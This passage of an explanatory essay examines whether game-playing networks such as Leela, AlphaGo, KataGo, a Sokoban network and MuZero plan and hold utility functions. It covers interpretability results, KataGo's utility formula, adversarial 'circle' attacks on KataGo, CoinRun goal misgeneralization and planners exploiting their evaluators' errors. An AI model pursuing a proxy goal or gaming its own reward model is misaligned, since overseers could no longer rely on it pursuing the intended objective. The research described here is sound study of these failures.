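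Cruz can't rule out that the network is doing sophisticated pattern matching. For example, L12H12 seems to respond to certain arrangements of destination squares, whether they occur early or late in a line. This could be part of a general method for looking ahead, or a large set of learned associations between squares. Either could meet Carlsmith's definition, depending on how closely an association has to resemble a simulation.

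There is less evidence for Go. In 2023, Haoxing Du studied how Leela Zero, a superhuman Go network, handles ladders, which are chases that can zigzag across the whole board. An attention head in the chess network can connect any two squares in one layer, but each layer of AlphaGo's networks combines only nearby points. In the 2016 policy network, information about a stone can spread at most 13 points in any direction, on a board 19 points wide. DeepMind's team worked around this for ladders by using a small look-ahead calculation outside the network to determine whether a ladder capture or escape would succeed, then including the result in the network's input.

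### Plans in a network that pushes boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a family of networks that play Sokoban without built-in search. The networks are recurrent, meaning they carry activations from one step to the next. The best-known version also runs its three layers three times per step.

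*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) summarizes why Guez and colleagues thought this network plans. It learned efficiently from its training data, could handle different numbers of boxes, and benefited from more computation. When they fed it the first position ten times for extra thinking time, its solve rate improved by 4.7%. The network passes Garfinkel's test, at least to a small extent, because it makes better decisions with more time and no further training.

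Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation of the network's plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affects what it does. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network also sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation before it has to push a box. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training encourages this behavior.

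*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the form of the plan in more detail. The network's activations are arranged in channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the level. Many channels directly represent how likely the network is to move in a certain direction, either soon or much later. Thomas Bush and colleagues also studied planning in such a network in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025). This line of work has shown that the planning mechanisms it identifies affect what the networks do.

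The evidence for a long plan is stronger in Sokoban than in chess. But a plan made of directions can lead to a destination without including a number for how good that destination is. The network might build a route by extending it from a box toward a marked square and dropping branches that run into walls. That could solve many levels without scoring a complete plan.

When the network circles, it uses up moves to get more time to compute. This doesn't show that it weighs the lost moves against the extra computation, because a network that had simply learned to circle whenever its plan was incomplete would behave the same way.

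### From look-ahead to an objective

A network can represent future moves without choosing its move for the result it leads to. It might favor a line because the line ends in a check, or because similar lines were common in its training data. To choose by an internal utility function, it would also have to evaluate the positions that different lines lead to and choose its move by comparing those evaluations.

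Jenner and colleagues' result about piece movements is the clearest evidence of evaluation. When they blocked information about what the third move makes possible, the network often gave less probability to the correct first move. This suggests that the network uses consequences to some extent, but not that it converts them into a score for winning. Cruz found that the head L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in longer puzzles that don't end in checkmate. A utility function would put both kinds of success on one scale. The two heads could contribute to a common score later in the network, or they could be separate mechanisms for recognizing good moves.

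Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and say they didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Corrupting the square where one line's third move lands often made the other line's first move more likely.

A system that compared the two futures would respond in this way, but part of the effect follows automatically from how a policy network produces probabilities. The network gives every move a score, then applies the exponential rule with a temperature of 1, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are two moves with equal scores, each gets 50%. If an intervention lowers one score by 1, the other move's probability rises to 73%, although nothing about that move has changed. Every policy network therefore compares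 its moves in this last step, including one that only imitates people. Cruz's experiment also shows that a move's score can depend on something that happens later in its own line. Whether the scores estimate each line's chance of winning is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from positions where the network goes wrong.

### Solutions the network finds but doesn't play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same Leela network solves partway through its computation and then gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which passes the activations from an intermediate layer straight to the network's output stage, to find the move the network would play if the remaining layers contributed nothing. These moves get steadily stronger with depth, with an Elo rating of 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at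 the end.

In some puzzles, the correct move is the network's first choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same difficulty conditions. They also required that the network play the rest of the solution with high probability after the correct first move.

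An intermediate layer could have picked the correct move by chance, so they repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar, but the effects were somewhat smaller. The most direct test used 2,068 puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still the first choice at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the link in L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's square removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the strongest other link in the same head. Another head partly does the same job as L12H12, so these figures probably understate how often the solution depends on look-ahead.

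The network usually plays a safer move instead. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's formulas to measure how each layer's preferred moves affect king safety and threats. In later layers, the preferred moves do more to protect the player's own king and less to attack the opponent's.

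To test whether this shift causes the failures, they calculated a direction in the activations that would make the policy give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and moved the layer 13 activations in that direction. The solve rate on a general set of puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and the same change recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Random directions had much less effect. They calculated the direction from the policy's own preferences, so a change in those preferences was expected. The solve rates are more informative because they show how often the less cautious moves were correct.

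When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. A network that copied this search perfectly would have solved nearly all of the puzzles, so copying a search doesn't explain these failures. These positions probably never came up in training, and the network applied a preference for safe moves that works well in most games.

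### A second goal or a bad estimate

A player who only wants to win will also reject a sacrifice if it underestimates the attack that follows, so this doesn't show that the network has another goal, such as keeping its king safe. It could still have such a goal, since Turner suggested that a trained system might pursue something that correlated with reward in training, and safe play is a good candidate.

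Leela's value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, helps to separate these explanations. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimates before and after the correct move, always from the point of view of the player making that move:

| Puzzles | Win, before | Draw, before | Loss, before | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
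| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the forgotten puzzles, the value output underestimates the position until the correct move is played. It was trained to predict the results of games in which both sides use search, and search almost always solves these puzzles, so its estimate of 21.6% is much too low. The policy and the value output therefore misjudge the position in similar ways. A bad estimate explains this better than a second goal does. If the network had recognized the win but preferred safety, we would expect a high value output and a policy that avoids the winning move.

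In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. So a program that used the value output to look one move ahead would almost always rank the correct move above the policy's choice in these puzzles. The raw policy evidently doesn't reproduce that comparison here, but the puzzles were selected because it fails on them, so they can't show how often it makes that comparison in general.

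### Does the policy depend on the value output?

AlphaZero's network outputs an explicit estimate of the game's result alongside its policy, and that estimate is an obvious candidate for the policy's utility function. When the program plays with search, the estimate determines most of what it does. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), replacing the value output with a random function would make AlphaZero's play almost random, while replacing the policy output with equal probabilities would weaken it only somewhat. The second claim may not hold for Go with short thinking times, since the 2016 AlphaGo lost 813 Elo points when a crude policy replaced its policy network.

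Without search, the value output has no effect on play. The policy and value outputs come from separate branches off the shared layers, and the policy branch doesn't receive the value branch's output, so deleting the value branch wouldn't change the raw network's moves.

The shared layers might still contain an estimate that both branches use, since training on results changes those layers too. Sandmann and colleagues' figures show that the outputs are at least roughly consistent. If a forecast assumes that the policy will choose the next move, it should satisfy

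V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · V(position after a)

where the sum runs over the legal moves and every value is from the same player's point of view. In the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which the policy still plays 16.9% of the time and which then wins with an estimated probability of about 76%. In the solved puzzles, the two figures are 70.4% and 63.0%.

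This agreement doesn't show which output depends on which. A player's policy depends on its evaluations if it chooses moves by their value, while a good forecaster's evaluations depend on how it expects the player to move. Two separate mechanisms trained on the same games could also agree without either affecting the other.

An intervention could separate these cases, but there seems to be no published experiment that changes an internal estimate of value and checks whether the policy changes too. Such an experiment would need care, because choosing a move depends on the differences in value between the positions that the moves lead to. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaZero's training objective as accurate evaluation of the current position. Suppose the network's internal values are 0.5 for a sacrifice and 0.2 for a quiet move. Adding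 0.2 to both would raise the value of the current position and leave the choice unchanged. If researchers raised the value output this way and the policy stayed the same, they would have learned very little.

The intervention would have to change the estimate for one line only. Researchers could start with Jenner and colleagues' method, because patching the square of a future move already affects one line much more than the others. They could repeat it while measuring both the policy and value outputs. If weakening a winning line lowered both the policy's probability for its first move and the estimated chance of winning, the two outputs would have a common cause. If only the policy changed, it would depend on information that the value output doesn't use.

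A common cause of both outputs might still be narrower than an estimate of winning. It could, for example, be a feature that detects when the enemy king has no escape squares. To rule this out, researchers would need lines that win in different ways, such as by checkmate, by capturing a queen or by promoting a pawn. They would have to find one internal quantity that tracks the chance of winning in all of these lines, and show that changing it for a single line changes how likely the network is to play that line.

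## What happens when the goal or the situation changes?

If AlphaGo's goal is stored in a separate part of the program, somebody could change that part without changing the rest. One way to test this is to change the scoring rule, keep all the trained weights, and see whether the program starts playing for the new goal. A factored system should pass because its scoring rule, its model of the game and its search are separate parts, whereas a policy that absorbed its goal during training has no separate scoring rule to change.

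Suppose we want a Go program to lose on purpose, so we reverse the rule that scores finished games. A loss now counts as +1 and a win as −1.

A raw network will play exactly as before if the goal changes, because its code never applies the scoring rule during a game. We would have to retrain it to make it favor moves that lead to a loss.

If the rule for winning is reversed, a program that searches every line to the end of the game will adapt immediately, because it applies the new rule to every finished board and finds a line that loses under the original rule. Go programs can search this completely only in small or specially structured endgames. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) compared a strong Go program with perfect play on puzzles of this kind, for which an optimal solver exists.

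AlphaGo Zero falls between these two. The reversed rule affects only the simulations that reach the end of the game, and the value network still scores all the others on the old scale. Suppose one move leads to a win and another to a loss, and the value network rates them at 0.8 and −0.8. If a fraction *f* of the simulations after each move reach a finished board, the averages are

Q(winning move) = 0.8 · (1 − f) − f

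Q(losing move) = −0.8 · (1 − f) + f

The losing move has the higher average only when *f* is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. In the opening *f* is close to zero, so the program would build a winning position and try to lose the game only near the end.

In the 2016 program, the two halves of each leaf's evaluation would roughly cancel. One half comes from the value network and the other from rollouts, which the program scores by the rule. If the value network rates a position at 0.6 and the rollouts used to average 0.6 as well, the new evaluation is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. The program would then choose its moves mostly by the differences between the value network's errors and the rollouts' errors. It would pass the test if it used only rollouts, but that version was much weaker.

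Reversing the sign of the value network as well doesn't work, because the network predicts results between players who both want to win. With the sign reversed, it would give a strong position a value of −0.8 for a player who wants to lose. But against an opponent who wants to win, that player can just keep passing, so the true value is close to +1. If the opponent also wants to lose, both players need a strategy that neither network has learned.

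### Changing the komi

A smaller change keeps winning as the goal but alters what counts as a win. The points that White gets for moving second are called komi. AlphaGo Zero trained only with a komi of 7.5, and its network doesn't receive the komi as an input. Suppose we lower the komi to 0.5, and Black has a choice near the end of a game:

| Move | Black's lead before komi | Wins at 7.5 | Wins at 0.5 |
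|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 4 points for certain | 0% | 100% |
| Gamble | 10 points with probability 0.15, otherwise 5 points behind | 15% | 15% |

A value network trained with a komi of 7.5 rates the solid move as a certain loss and the gamble as the better choice. Unless the search reaches the end of the game, the program will take the gamble and risk losing a game it had already won. It may play the gamble skillfully, since that is the right move under the rules it trained on.

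KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu ("lightvector" in the forum discussions), avoids this problem. It follows AlphaGo Zero's general design, but Wu varied the rules from game to game during training (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). He drew the komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and raised the standard deviation to 10 in 5% of games so that the network would also train on very unusual values. A user can set the komi before a game, and KataGo will play for that value with the same weights.

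KataGo's raw network can pass the changed-goal test when only the komi changes, even though it has no separate scoring rule. The goal is part of the network's input, along with the stones, and a lookup table with an extra column for komi would pass too. The test can therefore identify a factored system only if the network didn't train on the new goal.

### KataGo's written utility function

KataGo's search also maximizes something that its code calls a utility. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a thread on Life in 19x19, Wu defines utility as "the name for what KataGo aims to maximize, which blends winning and score". If *x* is the final margin in points, positive for a win, the two parts are

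u_win(x) = +1 if x > 0, and −1 if x < 0

u_score(x) = c · (2/π) · arctan( (x − x₀) / b )

Here *b* is the width of the board, *c* sets how much the score matters, and x₀ is the margin at which an extra point is worth most. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the average margin its network predicts. The search then maximizes the expected sum of the two parts. In the main training run, *c* was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 afterwards.

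Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and for playing handicap games. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning is a poor guide to endgames. The arctangent levels off far from x₀, so the term adds value to simple, likely gains but little to attempts at a huge, unlikely one.

The earlier choice between a certain half-point win (A) and a 90% chance of winning by 30 points, with a 10% chance of losing by 10 (B), shows what the setting does. On a full-sized board, with x₀ = 0 and correct forecasts, the expected utilities are:

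| Weight c | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.003 | 0.909 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.008 | 1.073 | B |

Changing one number changes the move without further training. Centering the curve on 26 points, move B's average margin, gives the same three choices.

KataGo can do this because its network predicts the final score as well as the winner. If a program has a probability p(x) for every final margin x, it can calculate the expected value of any utility function u over margins by summing p(x) · u(x). KataGo's search uses a quicker approximation based on the mean and spread of the predicted score. AlphaGo Zero's value network gives only the chance of winning, so no formula applied to its output can recover a preference for larger margins.

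*gtp_example.cfg*, an example settings file for KataGo, lists more of these controls. By default, winning has a weight of 1.0 and two score terms have weights of 0.10 and 0.30. A user can set the value of a draw between 0 and 1 wins, the number that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not determine. Some settings assign utility to moves instead of results. For example, one applies a small penalty for repeating patterns from earlier games.

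Another setting makes KataGo play as if it were much stronger or weaker than its opponent. Its play becomes safer or more aggressive because its forecasts change, while its utility weights stay the same. Someone who saw only the moves could easily mistake this for a change of goal.

### Forecasts and proposals made for the old goal

Even with a written utility function, KataGo's goal can't be freely swapped for another, because its forecasts depend on how it is likely to play. In the same thread, Wu gave the example of a game in which KataGo is behind. It can play a quiet move and lose by about 4 points, or start complications that usually lose by much more but sometimes win. Because its utility function mostly rewards winning, it chooses the complications and loses by 20 points on average. A score forecast of −20 is therefore correct for the games KataGo will play.

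Suppose a user sets the weight on winning to zero, so that only the score counts. The program should then play the quiet move, and the position is worth −4. The network will still forecast −20 for positions like this one, because the losing side gambled in its training games. Search can find the quiet move when it is near the current position, but the network's forecasts at the leaves of the search tree have the same kind of error. Because of this problem, Wu planned to replace the score that KataGo shows its users and keep the old forecast for calculating utility.

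Low priors are an even greater obstacle for KataGo than for AlphaGo. KataGo's documentation shows a position in which the correct move had a prior of only 0.008%, though this was still higher than almost all of the pointless moves on the board. With the constants in Wu's paper, KataGo gives an untried move its first visit only when

1.1 · P · √N > 0.2

approximately, where *P* is the move's prior and *N* the number of visits to the position. For a prior of 0.008%, that takes about five million visits. The example settings file allows 500 per move. That move was a good one for the goal KataGo trained on. Moves that make sense only for a different goal, such as filling in one's own territory in order to lose, would probably have even lower priors.

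People who want a Go program with a different goal usually train one. KataGo's *Extra Networks* includes a network for "kill-all Go", in which Black starts with 17 to 20 stones and has to keep the whole board, while White tries to make one living group anywhere. The network's developer started from a KataGo network, trained it further on the new game, and modified the program's code.

Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a 9 × 9 Go program from scratch on the final score margin instead of on winning or losing. They otherwise copied the design of Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero. After 1.4 million games of self-play, their program lost 14 of 15 games against a strong amateur. It was about as strong as a comparable program trained on winning and rated 3000, and it won only 15.5% of its games against a version rated 3500.

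It also played differently, often trying to increase its lead in balanced positions instead of settling for a narrow victory, and it lost as a result. Some of these attempts may have been right for a program that maximizes margin, but Pasqualini and colleagues describe them as self-delusional, which suggests that the forecasts were wrong too. The training also mixed two goals, since the network learned to predict the score but replaced its predecessor only if it won at least 55% of their 400 games.

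### A model that fits one policy

AlphaGo has the rules of Go built in, so at least its model of the game stays correct when its goal changes. MuZero has to learn its model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and Oliehoek, 2024) tests how far that model can be trusted when the behavior changes.

They trained MuZero on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards that the sequence really earned:

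error = | Σ γᵏ · (real reward at step k) − Σ γᵏ · (predicted reward at step k) |

For the actions MuZero tended to choose, the errors were close to zero over a few steps and grew over longer sequences. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. In two of the three tasks, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies the same agents learned later.

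He and colleagues then had the program plan with its model but without its policy network, treating all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model alone. This search did much worse on the cart task than the same search with the true rules, and it failed completely on the other two tasks. Restoring the policy network helped, and on two of the tasks it helped much more with the learned model than with the true rules. He and colleagues conclude that the policy network not only saves computation but also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

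The goal stayed the same in these experiments, but a new goal would usually require unfamiliar behavior, where the model was least reliable. MuZero's design adds another obstacle, because its model predicts internal states, which are lists of numbers trained to forecast rewards, values and moves. These states may not contain the facts a new scoring rule would need, so one can't simply write a new rule and apply it to them.

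### The cost of keeping goals separate

Beren Millidge makes a general argument from such cases in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). A policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another, so learned policies don't fit the common assumption that an intelligent system's goals and abilities are "orthogonal", or cleanly separable. The assumption does hold for a fully factored planner, in which one can swap the world model, the planner or the reward function.

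Engineers build unfactored systems anyway because an amortized policy takes much less computation to run than a planner. A program trained for one reward can also ignore information irrelevant to that reward, while a program that might receive any goal has to keep it in case another goal requires it. Millidge therefore treats full separation as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, with real systems at various points along it.

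A commenter objected that the orthogonality thesis usually makes a weaker claim, that for any goal there could be an intelligent system that pursues it. Go is consistent with both claims. People have trained strong programs for ordinary Go and adapted one for kill-all Go, so the same method can be used for different goals. But a trained network can't switch from ordinary Go to kill-all Go on request.

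KataGo is also evidence that a network can gain some flexibility without much extra training. It trains one network on boards of many sizes, and according to its documentation, up to the level of human professionals it learns at least as fast this way as on the full-sized board alone. Wu also found that training the network to predict the score and the owner of each point made it better at winning. Information beyond the result can help a network learn to predict the result. The drawback Millidge describes probably depends on how much the goals have in common, and winning with different komi takes mostly the same skills.

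In an online discussion of systems like MuZero, two people argued about whether a separate utility function would determine what a system pursues. One proposed an AI in a simulated world with a learned world model, a planner, and a handwritten utility function that counts diamonds. The other didn't trust a trained system to maximize diamonds, because nobody understands how goals operate inside trained networks. The first person replied that the utility function in this design isn't learned, and that the learned parts can't cause problems in the simulation if the model is accurate. The first person added that all three components would be imperfect in the real world, but errors in the model and the planner wouldn't necessarily make the system optimize strongly for the wrong thing.

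KataGo comes close to this design, and its model of the game is exact. Its learned parts still cause problems, because the search relies on the network's estimates for most of the game. The defender would count these problems as imperfect planning, which seems fair. The claim that such errors don't add up to a different goal is harder to defend, and we can check it against games in which KataGo makes very large errors.

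### Beating KataGo with a circle

In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, their best-known attack wins more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attack is simple enough for amateurs to copy, and it works against other superhuman Go programs.

The attacker first makes a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds the ring of stones that KataGo has put around that group. KataGo has many opportunities to save its ring, but it plays as if the ring were safe, and the attacker captures it.

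Since December 2022, Wu has started about 0.1% of KataGo's self-play training games from positions that arose in this attack. The resulting networks beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further and it won again, though less often when KataGo searched more. They also tried to build a more robust network by alternately training the attacker and the defender. *Iterated adversarial training* reports how a new attack did against that network.

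| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's network of December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| After repeated rounds against attackers | 512 | 81% |
| After repeated rounds against attackers | 4,096 | 4% |

A third defense was to change the network's design. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, like AlphaGo's, and a large ring might be hard for such a network to recognize. But a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, was still vulnerable. None of the defenses stopped newly trained attackers, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the circle.

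KataGo's project page announced its first official release with transformer models on 29 July 2026 and describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo models. There don't seem to be any published tests of these models against the circular attack, and the vision transformer result is a reason not to assume they are safe from it.

### A different goal or a false belief

These losses could mean that KataGo has a goal other than winning, that it falsely believes it is winning, or that it never had a goal. The false belief is the best explanation for the full program. KataGo's estimates give it a high chance of winning while its ring is in danger. If it preferred something else to winning, it could have recognized the danger and ignored it. More search also makes the attack less successful, as one would expect if search corrects a wrong estimate.

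Neither observation is quite conclusive about the raw network. A value network learns to forecast reward, so if it learned the wrong goal, the error would also appear as a wrong forecast. A search that reached the true result would correct it.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When Langosco's team moved it elsewhere, the agents still got past the obstacles skillfully, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for something other than the intended goal.

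The short description "get to the end of the level" predicts what the CoinRun agents do, even when this means missing the reward. No comparable description is known for KataGo's losses. A preference for surrounding stones doesn't qualify, because it would also have to predict KataGo's moves in ordinary games, where KataGo readily gives up stones when this helps it win. AlphaGo Zero with a changed komi is closer to the CoinRun agents, because it would go on playing well for a margin that no longer decides the game.

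The remaining explanation, that KataGo has no goal, depends on which games one counts. Someone who had seen only games against the circular attack would have little reason to say that KataGo plays to win, but that description fits nearly all its other games very well. One blind spot would be a weak reason to abandon it, since people who fall for the same trick every time can still want to win.

### When the search finds the evaluator's mistakes

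In the games against the attacker, both players steer toward positions that KataGo overrates. The attacker has learned to reach them because it wins from them, and KataGo chooses them because its estimates there are high. A search for high estimates also tends to find ones that are too high.

The more moves the program compares, the more it overestimates the one it picks. Suppose every move has a true value of 0, and each estimate contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate among 10 moves will be about 0.15 on average. With 100 moves this rises to about 0.25, and with 1,000 to about 0.32.

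Millidge describes this as the planner acting as an adversary to its own reward model. Reaching strange situations where the model wrongly predicts a high reward may be easier for a planner than earning the reward in the ordinary way. He mentions penalizing departures from an earlier policy as one remedy. MuZero's policy network has a similar effect because it keeps the search away from actions that the model evaluates inaccurately.

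Go offers some protection because the opponent chooses every second move. Suppose each of 10 moves has 10 possible replies, and the search assumes the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest estimate. The overestimate of 0.15 then becomes an underestimate of about 0.07. AlphaGo's search averages its evaluations instead of taking the highest or lowest, which weakens both effects. Self-play also helps, because a program that steers toward positions it overrates will lose games from them, and the next network will learn from those losses. Mistakes about positions that rarely occur in self-play can survive, probably including the mistakes about circular groups.

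KataGo can correct its evaluator during a search. It compares the network's estimate for each position in the tree with the average value the search later found below that position. If the network was too optimistic, KataGo lowers its estimates for other positions where the last moves and the stones around them were the same. Suppose the network rated a position at 0.30 and the search below it averaged 0.10, an error of 0.20. KataGo corrects for 45% of the error by default, so if this is the only such case so far, it will reduce an estimate of 0.25 for a similar position to 0.25 − 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.16.

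This correction makes sense because the network's output is an estimate of expected utility, which can be wrong given the rules of Go and the written formula. If the output were KataGo's utility function, it would define how good each outcome is for the agent, and a deeper search couldn't show that it was too optimistic.

A planner that learned its reward model and never checks it against a real result has no such standard while it runs. Its evaluator, including any mistakes, is then the closest thing it has to an explicit utility function. Millidge doubts that maximizing it would look like pursuing a coherent alien goal. He expects the planner's actions to be incoherent if it chooses plans because of noise in the evaluator.
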